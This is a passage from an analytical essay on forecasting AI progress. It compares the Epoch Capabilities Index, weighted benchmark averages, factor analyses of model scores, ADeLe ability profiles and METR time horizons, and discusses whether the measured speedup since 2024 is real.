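Since the first reasoning models in September 2024, the record has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without that kind of training. Extending the faster line gives 168.8 for 3 December 2026, with a 90% interval of 165.2 to 175.0 for a model that sets a record on that date. Fable 5 still held the record at the start of September, when the line had reached about 165. This is weak evidence of a slowdown, because the record moves only when a new model beats it and so tends to fall behind the line between releases.

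A forecaster who uses the index has to allow for changes in old scores. Epoch AI fits all the scores together, so adding a benchmark can change the scores of models that nobody has retested. In the data for Epoch AI's earlier analysis, *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Gemini 3 Pro scored 154.0 and GPT-5.2 scored 152.0. By September 2026, their scores were 153.1 and 153.3, respectively. These changes are within the margins of error, but they reversed the models' order.

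The list of benchmarks has also grown from 38 to 59 and now includes METR's time horizons. Anyone who uses current scores to check Epoch AI's rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of the horizon is therefore partly comparing METR's results with themselves. The effect is probably small among so many benchmarks, but a match is no longer fully independent evidence for the rule.

### An index with chosen weights

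Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, combines benchmarks more simply. Its Intelligence Index is a weighted average in which knowledge work, coding, science and a general category each count for 25%, according to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. In November 2026, PYMNTS reported in *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* that Claude Fable 5.2 led the index with a score of 65.

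The machine learning writer Sebastian Raschka breaks down some of the index's categories as they stood on 2 November. FrontierCode makes up 60% of the coding category (15% of the whole index), and Terminal-Bench makes up the other 40% (10% of the index). In the general category, accuracy on a knowledge test counts for 10% of the index, how rarely the model makes up answers on that test counts for 5%, and a set of very hard exam questions counts for 10%.

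This makes a change in the index easy to explain. A gain of 20 percentage points on FrontierCode adds three points to the index, whether the model went from 10% to 30% or from 70% to 90%. In the ECI, the value of such a gain depends on the benchmark's difficulty and slope, and is too complex to work out by hand. But the weights in the Artificial Analysis index are a judgment about what matters, and a company that cares mostly about coding could reasonably choose different ones.

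The ECI doesn't fully avoid this problem, because people still choose the benchmarks. Ho and colleagues point out that if a tester split one benchmark into two similar halves, the method would give the same questions roughly twice the weight.

For long-run forecasts, the larger problem with a weighted average is saturation. Artificial Analysis has to replace tests that have become too easy, and Raschka warns that scores from different versions of the index may differ because the tests changed as well as the models. To measure a trend over several years, a forecaster would have to connect the versions, which the ECI's method is meant to do.

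### The case for using an average

The main advantage of a joined scale is that it stays useful for longer than any single benchmark in it. A benchmark that is useful for only a year or two can still contribute to a much longer trend, because its results show how difficult the next benchmark is. Epoch AI can also reuse existing results, whereas METR has to time people on ever longer tasks. As Epoch AI explains, the method needs no new tests and no users to vote on models' answers.

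An average also reduces the effect of specialization. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on SWE-bench Verified than its overall capability would predict, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which tests recognizing places in images, several Claude models did worse than predicted, while Gemini models did better. A forecaster who followed only SWE-bench Verified might mistake one company's emphasis on coding for faster progress in AI generally. Such differences partly cancel out across many tests, though researchers dispute whether a single number can describe models with such different strengths.

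Companies may also train their models to do well on famous tests. Ho and colleagues looked for this by comparing benchmarks for which AI companies had published results with those for which they hadn't. Models scored 0.12 units higher on the benchmarks with published results, which is less than three months of progress, and random splits of the benchmarks often produced differences about as large. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because the comparison used only 19 benchmarks and training on one test could also raise scores on similar tests for which companies don't publish results.

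The most important advantage of an average in this debate is that it requires no theory of intelligence. Benson-Tilsen and Demski could disagree about whether a model forms concepts and still agree on its ECI. They could also agree on what would count as a slowdown, because anyone can check next year whether the ECI record has risen by 14 points.

Some forecasts use the index itself as the target, so they need no bridge assumption. Manifold's *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* is a market where people bet play money on the record at the end of the year. In one snapshot, the most popular range was 170 to 175, with a 29% chance. Epoch AI's trend line reaches 169.9 on 31 December, just below that range. Under the market's rules, if Epoch AI changes what the scores mean, the person who settles the market may adjust the scores or declare the result ambiguous.

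### What can a model with a given score do?

Most people who want a timeline forecast want to know when AI will do certain things, and they can't learn that from the index alone. Epoch AI describes an ECI value on its own as an abstract number. It publishes a curve for each benchmark that shows what a model with a given ECI should score, but this only converts the index back into test results. The index also leaves out price and speed, which often determine whether a company can use a model for a job.

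Two models with the same overall score can also have different abilities. Epoch AI calculates separate scores for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, and a model might score 160 in mathematics and 155 overall. A highly specialized model can get a low overall score even if it excels in its own field.

The forecaster's guess about which score corresponds to the target can easily matter more than the trend. At 14 points a year, the line reaches 180 around September 2027 and 200 around February 2029. Two people who accept the same data and line but set their thresholds 20 points apart will have forecasts 17 months apart. Epoch AI's 90% interval for a record model in early December 2026 spans about ten points, or roughly eight months of progress.

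A forecaster can choose a threshold by using a benchmark that resembles the target. The ECI now includes the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of paid freelance projects, so the forecaster could find the ECI score at which a model should complete 90% of them. But the curves for the hardest tests are the least reliable. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of new benchmarks, because few models have done well enough on them to show where scores start to climb. If so, a threshold based on such a curve would be too high, and the forecast date too late.

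## Is there one general capability or several?

A benchmark average gives each model a single capability score, on the assumption that this score and a test's difficulty and slope determine how the model does on the test. This works surprisingly well for language models, and researchers disagree about why. If one ability explains all the scores, a rising average is good evidence that AI will soon do tasks nobody has tested. If there are several abilities, the ones needed for what is being forecast may be improving more slowly than the average, or not at all.

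### How closely do scores agree?

Epoch AI compared pairs of benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.73. A rank correlation of 1 means two tests rank the models in the same order, and 0 means the orders are unrelated. The median was 0.79 for two tests of the same kind, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for tests of different kinds. A model's rank on a math test therefore predicts its rank on a coding test almost as well as its rank on another coding test does.

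Principal component analysis measures how much of the variation in scores a single number can capture. Suppose four models take two tests:

| Model | Coding | Math | Average | Coding minus math |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 40 | 30 | −20 |
| B | 40 | 20 | 30 | +20 |
| C | 60 | 80 | 70 | −20 |
| D | 80 | 60 | 70 | +20 |

The mean score on each test is 50. If you guessed 50 for all eight scores, your squared errors would add up to 4,000. If you instead guessed each model's average, such as 30 for both of A's scores and 70 for both of C's, every guess would be off by 10 and the squared errors would add up to 800. The models' averages therefore account for 80% of the variation.

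In this example the average is the first principal component, the single number per model that accounts for the most variation in the scores. The second component, which accounts for the most of what remains, is the difference between the coding and math scores. It accounts for the remaining 20%. Factor analysis is a related method that treats each score as the result of one or more hidden factors, plus something specific to the test. Both methods work from the correlations between tests, so neither can show what causes those correlations.

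In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2023) found that one general factor accounted for 66% of the variation among 591 models on 12 benchmarks. The usual figure for people is 40 to 50%. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75% for 156 models on ten benchmarks, and in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) found 90% for 19 models on five. These percentages aren't directly comparable, because a high share is easier to reach with fewer tests. With five uncorrelated tests, the first component would account for at least 20% of the variation, but with 12 it might account for little more than 8%.

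Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025) applied the method to the data behind the ECI. The first component accounted for about half the variation, and every benchmark contributed to it positively. The second, which was only borderline significant, was high for models that did well on agent tasks, such as operating a computer, but badly on vision and very hard math. The five models with the highest values were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, which explains the title. Epoch AI filled in the many missing scores with estimates from the most similar cases, which may have made the data look more regular than they are.

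### Predicting tests a model hasn't taken

If a few numbers describe a model well, they should predict its scores on tests it hasn't taken. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, tested this with 2,604 published scores from 84 models on 133 benchmarks. They repeatedly hid half of each model's scores and predicted them from the remaining scores. Predictions were best with two factors and got worse with more. The first factor followed general capability. The second separated long-context and coding tests from web research and competition math, and four of the five models at its coding end were Claude models.

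Their final method, BenchPress, had a median error of 4.6 percentage points on the hidden scores. When two models' true scores on a benchmark differed by at least five points, it ranked them correctly 92% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did better, with a median error of 3.5 points, when given the names of the models and benchmarks along with some similar models' scores. Without the names, its error rose to 4.7 points, so part of its advantage came from what it had already learned about those models and benchmarks.

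A forecaster is more interested in new models. Zeng and Papailiopoulos used BenchPress to predict the scores of 27 models, using only data from earlier releases and a few of each model's own scores. The median error was 9.2 points with one known score, 4.8 with five and 2.6 with ten. The improvement is overstated because they counted each known score as a prediction with no error. If a model has 25 scores, revealing ten makes 40% of its errors zero, however well BenchPress predicts the rest.

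The predictions also got worse when the researchers removed models that closely resembled the target, or when they predicted the newest models from only the oldest ones. A general factor therefore supports predictions of how a model much like existing ones will score on a new benchmark. It gives much weaker support for predictions about a very different kind of AI, or about work that doesn't resemble any benchmark.

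### Does one ability cause the pattern?

Epoch AI's article describes two possible explanations for the first component. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability determines how well a model does at tasks that seem unrelated, so improving that ability improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and developers work on all of them because customers want them all. Similarly, building roads doesn't improve orchestras, but rich countries tend to have better roads, hospitals and orchestras than poor ones.

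Benchmark scores would look about the same in both worlds, but the forecasts would differ. In the contingent world, developers have to pay for each improvement separately, so AI may stay bad at a task that nobody has collected training data for, however high the average rises. If investment slowed, spillover between skills would also do less to keep progress going. Epoch AI treats the Claude component as slight evidence for this world, since Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and its models didn't become exceptional at advanced math. Developers' heavy spending on specialized training data may be better evidence, though they might spend the money even if skills carried over well.

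Benchmark scores agree partly because newer models tend to score higher across benchmarks, just as shoe size correlates with vocabulary among children aged four to twelve because both increase with age. Krakauer allowed for this by fitting a trend over time to each benchmark and analyzing how far each model was above or below it. The first component's share fell from 90% to 77%, so most of the agreement remains after accounting for release date.

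That remaining agreement could still come from how similar the models are. Most share a basic design, learn from overlapping text and come from companies trying to improve on the same well-known tests. The tests also overlap. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson pointed out in 1916 that scores will be correlated if each test draws on a mixture of many abilities, even if no single ability affects them all. Ilić and Gignac suspected that their benchmarks were too alike, and declined to call their factor "artificial general intelligence". They thought it was closer to achievement, meaning knowledge and skills a system has acquired.

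Krakauer argues that the general factor is weakening as companies specialize. On four benchmarks, the first component's share was 92% among models from March 2023 to March 2024 but 64% among those from after September 2024. The second group contained only four models, too few to establish a decline. He also removed the first component and found that seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. But the negative correlations are mostly a result of the arithmetic. Once you subtract a model's average, a model that scores above it on one test must score below it on another, as in the table above. With five tests of roughly equal weight, the average remaining correlation will be about −0.25 whatever the models are like.

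Correlations stayed positive between competition math and graduate-level science, and between school arithmetic and writing short programs. These pairings suggest at least two kinds of skill beneath the general factor, though 19 models are a small sample.

### Where one number fails

Ho and colleagues rate each model with a single number for simplicity, though they don't believe it describes a model fully. The number usually predicted scores well. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, it accounted for 81% of the variation on average. Claude models were among the exceptions, doing better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench.

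The difference in coding has lasted. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) compares each Claude model's general ECI with its separate scores for software engineering and math. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains that these scores keep each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general index but re-estimate the model's capability from only that field's benchmarks. Most generations of Claude scored higher in software engineering than overall. The gap in math may be closing, since the math scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were both within one point of their general scores.

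These gaps show only how a model differs from other models. If every company neglected the same skill, benchmarks of that skill would count as difficult, and no model would appear weak at it.

Adding people to the index reveals some of these shared weaknesses. *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone*, from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, treats groups of people as if they were models. Three volunteers got every question right on VPCT, a visual test of simple physics that is hard for AI. Highly educated people outside their own field scored only 22% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate science questions, below the 25% expected from guessing. Models tend to do better on GPQA Diamond than on VPCT. With all 38 benchmarks included, the average person ranked above experts, partly because researchers had mostly tested ordinary people on puzzles and experts on hard science.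 The lab got a sensible order only by removing eight benchmarks that are easy for people.

An August 2026 Bayesian version of the index puts those benchmarks back and gives every model and group of people four abilities instead of one. Each benchmark weights the four differently, and a strong ability can make up for a weak one. The researchers chose names for the abilities after seeing which benchmarks depended on each.

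| Ability | Typical benchmarks | Best models compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI, VPCT | Near educated non-specialists, on course to match experts by spring 2027 |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | GPQA, FrontierMath | Above every human group |
| Agentic capabilities | Remote Labor Index, SWE-Bench Pro | Near educated non-specialists, on course to pass groups of experts by mid-2027 |
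| Older question answering | OpenBookQA, BoolQ | Unknown, because nobody has recently tested the best models |

AI passed experts in May 2025 on the lab's earlier single scale. With four separate abilities, the date depends on which kind of expertise the forecaster means. The lead in science also probably reflects how much the models remember more than how well they can do research.

Only 6% of the possible scores were available, about six per model or group, which is very little for estimating four abilities. Repeated runs produced different sets of abilities until the researchers assumed that experts are at least as good as non-specialists at everything, and that each new model in a series is probably better than the last. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently and put the best models below the average person in fluid intelligence. The four-ability version predicted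 left-out scores much better than a single scale did, which is good evidence that one number isn't enough when people are included, but weaker evidence that there are exactly these four abilities.

### Naming the abilities in advance

All these methods find abilities by looking at differences between test takers. The ADeLe team points out that an ability shared by every model, or missing from every model, causes no differences and so never appears as a factor. This is a serious problem for concept-based forecasters, because if Benson-Tilsen is right that no current model forms concepts as people do, factor analysis of those models couldn't detect the missing ability.

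ADeLe (annotated demand levels) starts from the tasks instead. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) wrote 18 scales for rating what a question demands of whoever answers it. Eleven cover thinking skills such as logical reasoning, attention and understanding other minds, and five cover fields of knowledge. The other two cover how unusual the question is and how much work it involves. Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to "5 or more", and every level has a written description and three example questions. A puzzle about where Sally will look for a marble that someone moved while she was away might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

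A language model rated 16,108 questions from 63 tasks on the scales, and the researchers checked its ratings against people's. To build a model's profile, they give it the questions and plot its success rate against the demand level on each scale. A model that still succeeds on questions that demand a lot of logical reasoning gets a high score for that ability. The profile doesn't depend on how other models did, so adding a new model doesn't change existing scores, whereas it can change ECI scores.

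Profiles can explain failures as well as predict them. If a model's scores on four abilities are 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a question demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, the model will probably fail because it scores only 2 on the second ability, where the question demands 4. For more accurate predictions, Zhou and colleagues trained a separate program for each model to estimate its chance of success from the demand ratings.

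They measured accuracy with AUROC, the chance that the program gave a higher probability of success to a randomly chosen question the model got right than to one it got wrong. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. For 15 models, the programs scored between 0.73 and 0.85 on kinds of tasks they had not seen before, compared with 0.78 to 0.88 on new questions from familiar tasks. You can't make such predictions from a model's average score, because it implies the same chance of success on every question in a test.

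In the more demanding comparison, with programs that learn directly from a question's text, Zhou and colleagues report that ADeLe did better, especially on new tasks. According to *recent progress on the science of evaluations*, a post by one of the co-authors, its AUROC was only marginally higher than that of a language model trained for the purpose. But its probabilities were much more trustworthy, differing from the actual success rates by about 2 percentage points on average, compared with 7.5 for the language model.

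Measuring abilities accounts for only part of this accuracy. Zhou and colleagues expected much of it to depend on how unusual a question is, how much work it involves and how easily someone could guess the answer, which they rate on an additional scale. The amount of work is close to METR's measure of human time, so ADeLe partly includes the main indicator that task-based forecasters use.

The ratings also suggest why benchmark scores agree so closely. Many tests overlap in the way Thomson described, because each requires several abilities, including some its designers never claimed to measure. In an analysis of 14 benchmarks, the abilities claimed and the abilities tested matched by at most 40%, and for nine benchmarks they did not match at all.

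### AGI as a set of abilities

Some researchers define AGI as a set of abilities. In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and colleagues define it as AI with at least the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They take their list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, the leading account of how human mental abilities are related, and combine an AI's results on them into a percentage.

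Such a definition shows what a system still lacks, but an overall percentage can hide it. Suppose a definition has ten equally weighted abilities, and AI reaches the required level in nine of them in 2028 and in the last one in 2040. The total would be at least 90% in 2028, although AGI would still be 12 years away. Extrapolating the total would probably give a date for AGI that is far too early. Forecasting each ability separately avoids this mistake, because the forecast date for AGI is then the date when the last ability is expected to reach the required level.

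The definition also relies on a theory of human abilities that psychologists developed by studying how people differ, and models may have different strengths and weaknesses. The ADeLe team also drew its initial list partly from psychology, but then checked whether its scales predicted which questions models would get right. It found that the initial choice of abilities mattered little as long as researchers tested them this way and kept the useful ones. Hendrycks and colleagues' list serves mainly as a target, while ADeLe's scales are indicators.

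### Between concepts and averages

Ability profiles combine parts of both approaches. They use theoretical terms such as "logical reasoning", as a concept-based forecaster would, but they also predict results that anyone can check. This partly meets Kokotajlo's demand for a way to measure abilities and shows that a claim about an ability can improve predictions about tasks.

It also suggests a test of whether concepts help a forecast. Somebody could write another scale for how much a task requires a new concept, rate existing tasks on it, and see whether the ratings improve predictions for tasks the program hasn't seen. If they did, Kokotajlo would have the evidence he asked for. Otherwise, forecasters would have less reason to consider concepts. Unlike factor analysis, this test could work even if every current model lacked the ability, because all of them would fail as the demand increased.

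Benson-Tilsen would probably object that the scale would rate the task, while his distinction depends on how a model got its idea, and a model might solve the task by copying. ADeLe's rating for unusual questions only partly solves this, since a question can look new while its solution is in the training data. He could also repeat his objection to short, easily scored tasks. ADeLe already has a scale for learning and abstraction, on which reasoning models did better than other models. That is evidence of progress on something related to concepts, but only within single questions.

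ADeLe doesn't yet produce dates, because it predicts how an existing model will do on a new task, and a timeline forecast needs the abilities of future models. The 15 published profiles cover no model newer than early 2025. To forecast the automation of AI research, someone would have to profile many newer models, extend the trend for each ability and rate how much of each ability the research demands. Rating the research may be the hardest step, because ADeLe's scales are meant for individual questions and a research project can take months.

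## Can the amount of progress be measured?

Claims that AI progress is exponential, speeding up or slowing down are about how much models improve, so a score that only ranks models can't support them. In *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (2026), Gregory Lewis argues that neither the ECI nor METR's time horizons show how much better one model is than another.

### Orders, intervals and ratios

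An ordinal scale gives only an order, like finishing positions in a race. The third-place runner may finish one second or one hour behind the runner-up. On an interval scale, equal differences in the number mean equal differences in the thing measured, as with degrees Celsius. A ratio scale also has a true zero. Twenty minutes is twice as long as ten, but 20°C isn't twice as hot as 10°C, because 0°C is just the point where water freezes.

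Saying that progress is accelerating requires an interval scale, because it means comparing one year's gain with the next, and saying that capability doubles every year requires a ratio scale.

Even real units don't always settle the matter. Suppose a company releases a faster car each year for three years.

| Measure | First car | Second car | Third car | Gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed in km/h | 30 | 60 | 120 | 30, then 60 |
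| Doublings of speed since the first car | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1, then 1 |
| Minutes to travel a kilometer | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 1, then 0.5 |

Progress is accelerating in the first row, steady in the second and slowing in the third. All three are correct, and which one to use depends on why you care about the cars.

Lewis describes two steps in interpreting a test score. The first goes from the score to the ability the test measures, and the second from that ability to whatever people care about. The ranking usually stays the same through both steps. If you get six questions out of ten right on a math test and I get four, you are probably better at math than I am. But we could only say you are 50% better if both steps were almost exact.

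Lizka Vaintrob's *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* applies this to FrontierMath, which has about 300 problems. If a new model solves 60 more than the last one, its score rises by 20 percentage points. The new model may be much better at mathematics, or it may have picked up one skill that 60 similar problems happened to require. Sometimes it isn't even clear which model is better. Vaintrob compares a model that solves about 40% of the ordinary problems and 20% of the hardest ones with a model that solves 60% of the ordinary problems and 5% of the hardest ones.

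Combining many benchmarks might cancel out such distortions, but Vaintrob doubts it. Testers tend to build benchmarks that distinguish between the models available at the time, so 20 benchmarks with the same trend may provide only as much evidence as about three independent ones.

### How the ECI gets its units

The ECI's method converts benchmark scores into capability with a logistic curve, and the choice of curve affects the distances between models. Statisticians also use the complementary log-log curve, which is S-shaped too but approaches 100% faster than it leaves zero. Suppose three models score 27%, 50% and 88% on the same benchmark. The table shows where each curve places them, with the benchmark's slope set to 1 and its difficulty to 0.

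| Curve | Score of 27% | Score of 50% | Score of 88% | Second gap divided by first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, ln[*p*/(1 − *p*)] | −0.99 | 0 | 1.99 | 2.0 |
| Complementary log-log, ln[−ln(1 − *p*)] | −1.16 | −0.37 | 0.75 | 1.4 |
| Straight line, *p* | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 1.7 |

The third model's lead over the second is twice the second's lead over the first with the logistic curve, but only 1.4 times as large with the complementary log-log curve. Benchmark results don't clearly favor one curve. When Ho and colleagues replaced the logistic curve with a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, the line fitted the scores about equally well, with an R² of 0.868 instead of 0.864.

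Lewis considers this a fairly minor problem for long trends. Across models, the ECI correlates at about 0.97 with a simple ranking, so any reasonable curve would produce a similar chart. He worries more that the method uses the same shape of curve for every benchmark. It treats going from 27% to 50% as the same gain as going from 73% to 88%, whether the benchmark covers geometry or computer use. Without that assumption, the scores can establish only an order.

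An index could fix part of this problem by giving every benchmark the same slope. One extra unit of capability would then multiply a model's odds of success by the same factor on every benchmark. That would be a real unit, but only of the ability to answer benchmark questions. Lewis compares this with chess, where the best programs never lose to people. The programs are infinitely better when measured by the odds of winning, but they win largely because people eventually make a clear mistake and programs don't.

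Different measures give very different sizes for past advances. Many people thought the advance from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was smaller than the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. It was about twice as large by Ho and colleagues' method, and about 30 times as large when measured in minutes of time horizon. Ho and colleagues suggested that the many models released between GPT-4 and GPT-5 had made GPT-5 seem less impressive, or that their own data on early models were too sparse.

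Lewis doesn't conclude that every scale is equally bad, because people can sometimes rank gaps by size without having a unit for them. Most would agree that the gap in democracy between the United States and North Korea is bigger than the one between Iceland and the United States. Similarly, some jumps between models are plainly bigger than others, but knowing that isn't enough to draw a curve.

### Minutes or doublings?

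Time horizons seem to avoid these problems because minutes have a true zero and a fixed size. Vaintrob counts them among the more natural measures for this reason. But METR estimates a time horizon of 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6, released ten weeks later. If capability is proportional to minutes, that 426-minute gain was a greater advance than all the progress from the invention of the computer to Opus 4.5.

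The same upgrade looks ordinary when measured in doublings. The horizon doubled about 1.3 times between the two models, compared with 13 times between GPT-2 and Opus 4.5. If a quantity keeps doubling, its latest increase will look large in absolute terms, because each doubling adds as much as the quantity had reached before.

The choice of curve also changes the estimates, by up to about 0.6 of a doubling for Opus 4.6 in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). The success rate matters too, and can reverse the order of two models. When Opus 4.5 came out, it had the longest 50% horizon METR had published, but its 80% horizon was 27 minutes, shorter than the 32 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, according to METR's announcement, *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50% time horizon of around 4 hrs 49*.

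Lewis suggests that the exponential may come from how people work instead of how AI improves. He proposes that the time a person needs for a task grows exponentially with how far the task exceeds their ability. An adult who knows the multiplication tables can answer a multiplication question in a second, whereas a child has to work it out. A hard exam question might take a mathematics PhD student an hour but take the same adult weeks of study.

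Suppose that each step up in difficulty makes a task take people ten times as long, so that tasks at successive steps take 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 minutes. If AI can do tasks one step harder each year, its time horizon grows tenfold a year, even though the difficulty it can handle rises at a constant rate. This would explain how a nearly straight ECI trend and an exponential time-horizon trend can describe the same models.

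Research on people gives the idea some support. Psychologists find that people's times on a task differ by multiples, with some people taking two or three times as long as others, and they often model ability as a factor that divides the time. METR likewise found that its own engineers were about ten times faster than the people it hired on tasks from METR's own code. A "two-hour task" therefore takes two hours only for a certain kind of person. If the idea is right, timing a different group would multiply all the task lengths by roughly the same factor.

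None of this shows that difficulty is a truer scale than time. Employers pay for hours, so a forecaster who wants to know how large a piece of human work AI can take over at once has good reason to measure in hours. Growth on that scale is exponential, but this doesn't imply that AI is becoming exponentially more intelligent, or that a model with a horizon a thousand times longer than a person's would be superhuman. Lewis asks what time horizon an average physicist would have needed to discover general relativity in 1915.

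### Did progress speed up in 2024?

Both measures began rising faster in 2024. Epoch AI fitted two connected lines to the scores of the 17 models that set an ECI record between December 2021 and December 2025. In the best fit, the record rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and 15 after. The 90% interval for the speedup was wide, from 1.3-fold to 3.1-fold. METR's time horizons began growing 40% faster in October 2024.

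Ho and colleagues had found almost the same bend, a 1.95-fold speedup, in the earlier version of the index. When they tested their method on simulated data in which progress never sped up, it still showed a speedup 38% of the time on average, so a bend in such a line is by itself weak evidence of a real speedup.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) used a stricter test. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of each series, checked how well each curve predicted the following six months, then added another AI model to the data and repeated this. For the ECI, the logarithm of the time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks, the best predictions came from fitting one line to reasoning models and another to other models. Reasoning models started higher and then improved two to three times as fast. The result held when Epoch AI adjusted for how often companies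 released models.

The fourth series, based on the machine learning problems in WeirdML, showed no speedup. Epoch AI suggests this may be because WeirdML gives a model only five attempts and no outside tools, unlike the conditions companies now train for. The series also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models. The three series that sped up consist mostly of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Epoch AI warns that progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

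Lewis thinks a change in the mix of benchmarks could have produced the bend in both measures. Around 2024, testers introduced many new benchmarks of mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, the new models' strongest areas. A model that does especially well on these benchmarks gets a higher general score. If testers had added as many image recognition benchmarks instead, the same models might have gained less. Lewis also found that benchmarks from 2024 onward had slopes about 1.5 times as steep as earlier ones, so they separate similar models more sharply.

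METR's tasks didn't change in the same way, because models from different years take the same set. But METR built that set by combining very short tasks with longer ones, and the bend appears at about the time models had mastered the short ones. A long task is roughly a series of steps that all have to succeed. If a model's success rate on each step rises from 90% to 95%, its success rate on ten steps in a row rises from 35% to 60%. The same improvement therefore looks much larger once models differ mainly on the longer tasks.

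Lewis admits that a real speedup would fit the data as well as this explanation does. The ECI's method estimates each benchmark's slope and is supposed to correct for differences between them. The older benchmarks may also have gentle slopes only because most of the models tested on them score near the top or bottom. WeirdML shows no speedup, but this doesn't settle the matter, since Lewis can attribute it to WeirdML being a single benchmark whose mix never changed.

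The commenters mostly agreed with Lewis about the scales, and one wrote that basically everyone who works on these measures agrees. None of them tested his explanation of what happened in 2024. Epoch AI's report came out four months before the essay, so it isn't a reply to that explanation either.

One piece of evidence depends much less on units because it relies on the order of models' scores, which stretching the scale can't change. In Epoch AI's data from September 2026, OpenAI's o1-mini, a small reasoning model released in September 2024, scores 136.6. No model without reasoning training scored higher until GPT-4.5 in February 2025. This new kind of training apparently put a small model more than five months ahead of the best models without it, although the margins of error overlap and a different mix of tests could have changed the order.

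The faster rate since 2024 is harder to confirm. The slow trend of 6 points a year covers scores from about 126 to 138, and the fast trend of 14 points a year covers scores from about 137 to 162. These ranges hardly overlap, so steady progress would produce the same pattern if equal improvements added more points near the top of the scale. Something real probably changed in 2024, at least in mathematics and programming, but a forecaster shouldn't treat "twice as fast" as a measured fact.

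The same difficulty affects newer claims. According to a summary by Globaia, METR estimated in November 2026 that the pace of progress at Anthropic had about doubled. The benchmark trend behind the estimate comes from Anthropic's own version of the ECI. METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgment much more than is ideal.

### Forecasting a date without a meaningful unit

A forecaster doesn't always need to know how much progress there has been. Suppose every model that scores at least 180 on some index can do the target job, and no model below 180 can. The date to forecast is then when the first model reaches 180, whether or not the step from 170 to 180 is as large as the step from 160 to 170. Relabeling the scale without changing the order would change the threshold's number but not the date.

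That argument is enough for recognizing the event, but not for predicting it. You can use a thermometer with uneven markings to tell when water is boiling, as long as the line at the boiling point is correct. To predict when the water will boil, you also need to know how the reading will rise.

The choice of scale affects that prediction because a line that is straight on one scale is curved on another. For example, the two Opus models are 73 days apart, and the horizon grew by 426 minutes between them. If the horizon keeps gaining 426 minutes every 73 days, it will reach a working month, or 167 hours, about 52 months after Opus 4.6. If it keeps doubling at the rate between the two models, it will take seven months.

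Two models are too few to forecast from, but with more data we can choose the scale on which the trend is most regular. METR's horizons fit an exponential far better than a straight line, so doublings are the better scale for extending that trend. The forecast only requires the trend in doublings to stay regular up to the threshold, even if doublings don't measure "true" capability.

One of Lewis's commenters made a similar point by comparing the problem to engineering. Even the Kelvin scale isn't obviously right for every purpose, since cooling something by one degree is far harder near absolute zero than at room temperature. Engineers decide which outcome they need, find something they can measure, and keep checking whether a model connecting the two still works.

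The threshold argument fails if models with the same score have different strengths, so that only some of them can do the job. It also fails if the scale changes, as it did when METR revised its tasks in January 2026. The revision raised GPT-5's horizon by about 0.6 of a doubling, so a forecaster who kept a threshold set with the old tasks would have predicted a date nearly three months too early.

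More often, nobody knows where the threshold is. Lewis notes that forecasters tend to choose a number, such as a one-month horizon, and then focus on extrapolating the trend, although nobody can test the link between the number and the event until a model reaches that number.

Some forecasters convert a model's gain into months of progress to avoid comparing points with minutes. *Bayesians are updating too much on AI capability speed* does this for Claude Opus 4.5. It assumes that Anthropic's Opus models should have improved at the same rate as its Sonnet models, and uses that rate to calculate when Opus should have reached each of Opus 4.5's scores.

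| Measure | Opus 4.5 compared with expectation |
|---|---|
| 50% time horizon | 4.5 months ahead |
| Share of METR's tasks completed | 2.4 months ahead |
| ECI | 1.3 months ahead |
| SWE-bench, a test of fixing software bugs | about a week behind |
| 80% time horizon | 1 month behind |

The five results share a unit but disagree even about whether the model was ahead. The conversion also requires choosing a scale. The author extended a straight line for the ECI and an exponential for the horizons. A plain lag, such as o1-mini's lead of more than five months, doesn't need a scale because it depends only on which model reached a level first.

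### Milestones, samples and money

Vaintrob suggests tracking named milestones directly instead of turning them into points. People can check a claim such as "An AI agent ran a company's payroll for a year without help", and the date it happened doesn't depend on any scale. Milestones also suit questions about order, such as whether AI will automate programming before it automates laboratory work. But a single milestone doesn't show how close AI is to reaching it. A forecaster can add easier milestones along the way, but has to decide how far apart they are, which brings back the problem of units.

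Another suggestion is to compare samples of old and new models' work side by side. A reader learns more about the difference from two legal briefs than from a five-point gain in a benchmark score, and can notice faults that no test was designed to detect. This works only while the judges can tell good work from bad, and few people could usefully compare two proofs that are each thousands of pages long.

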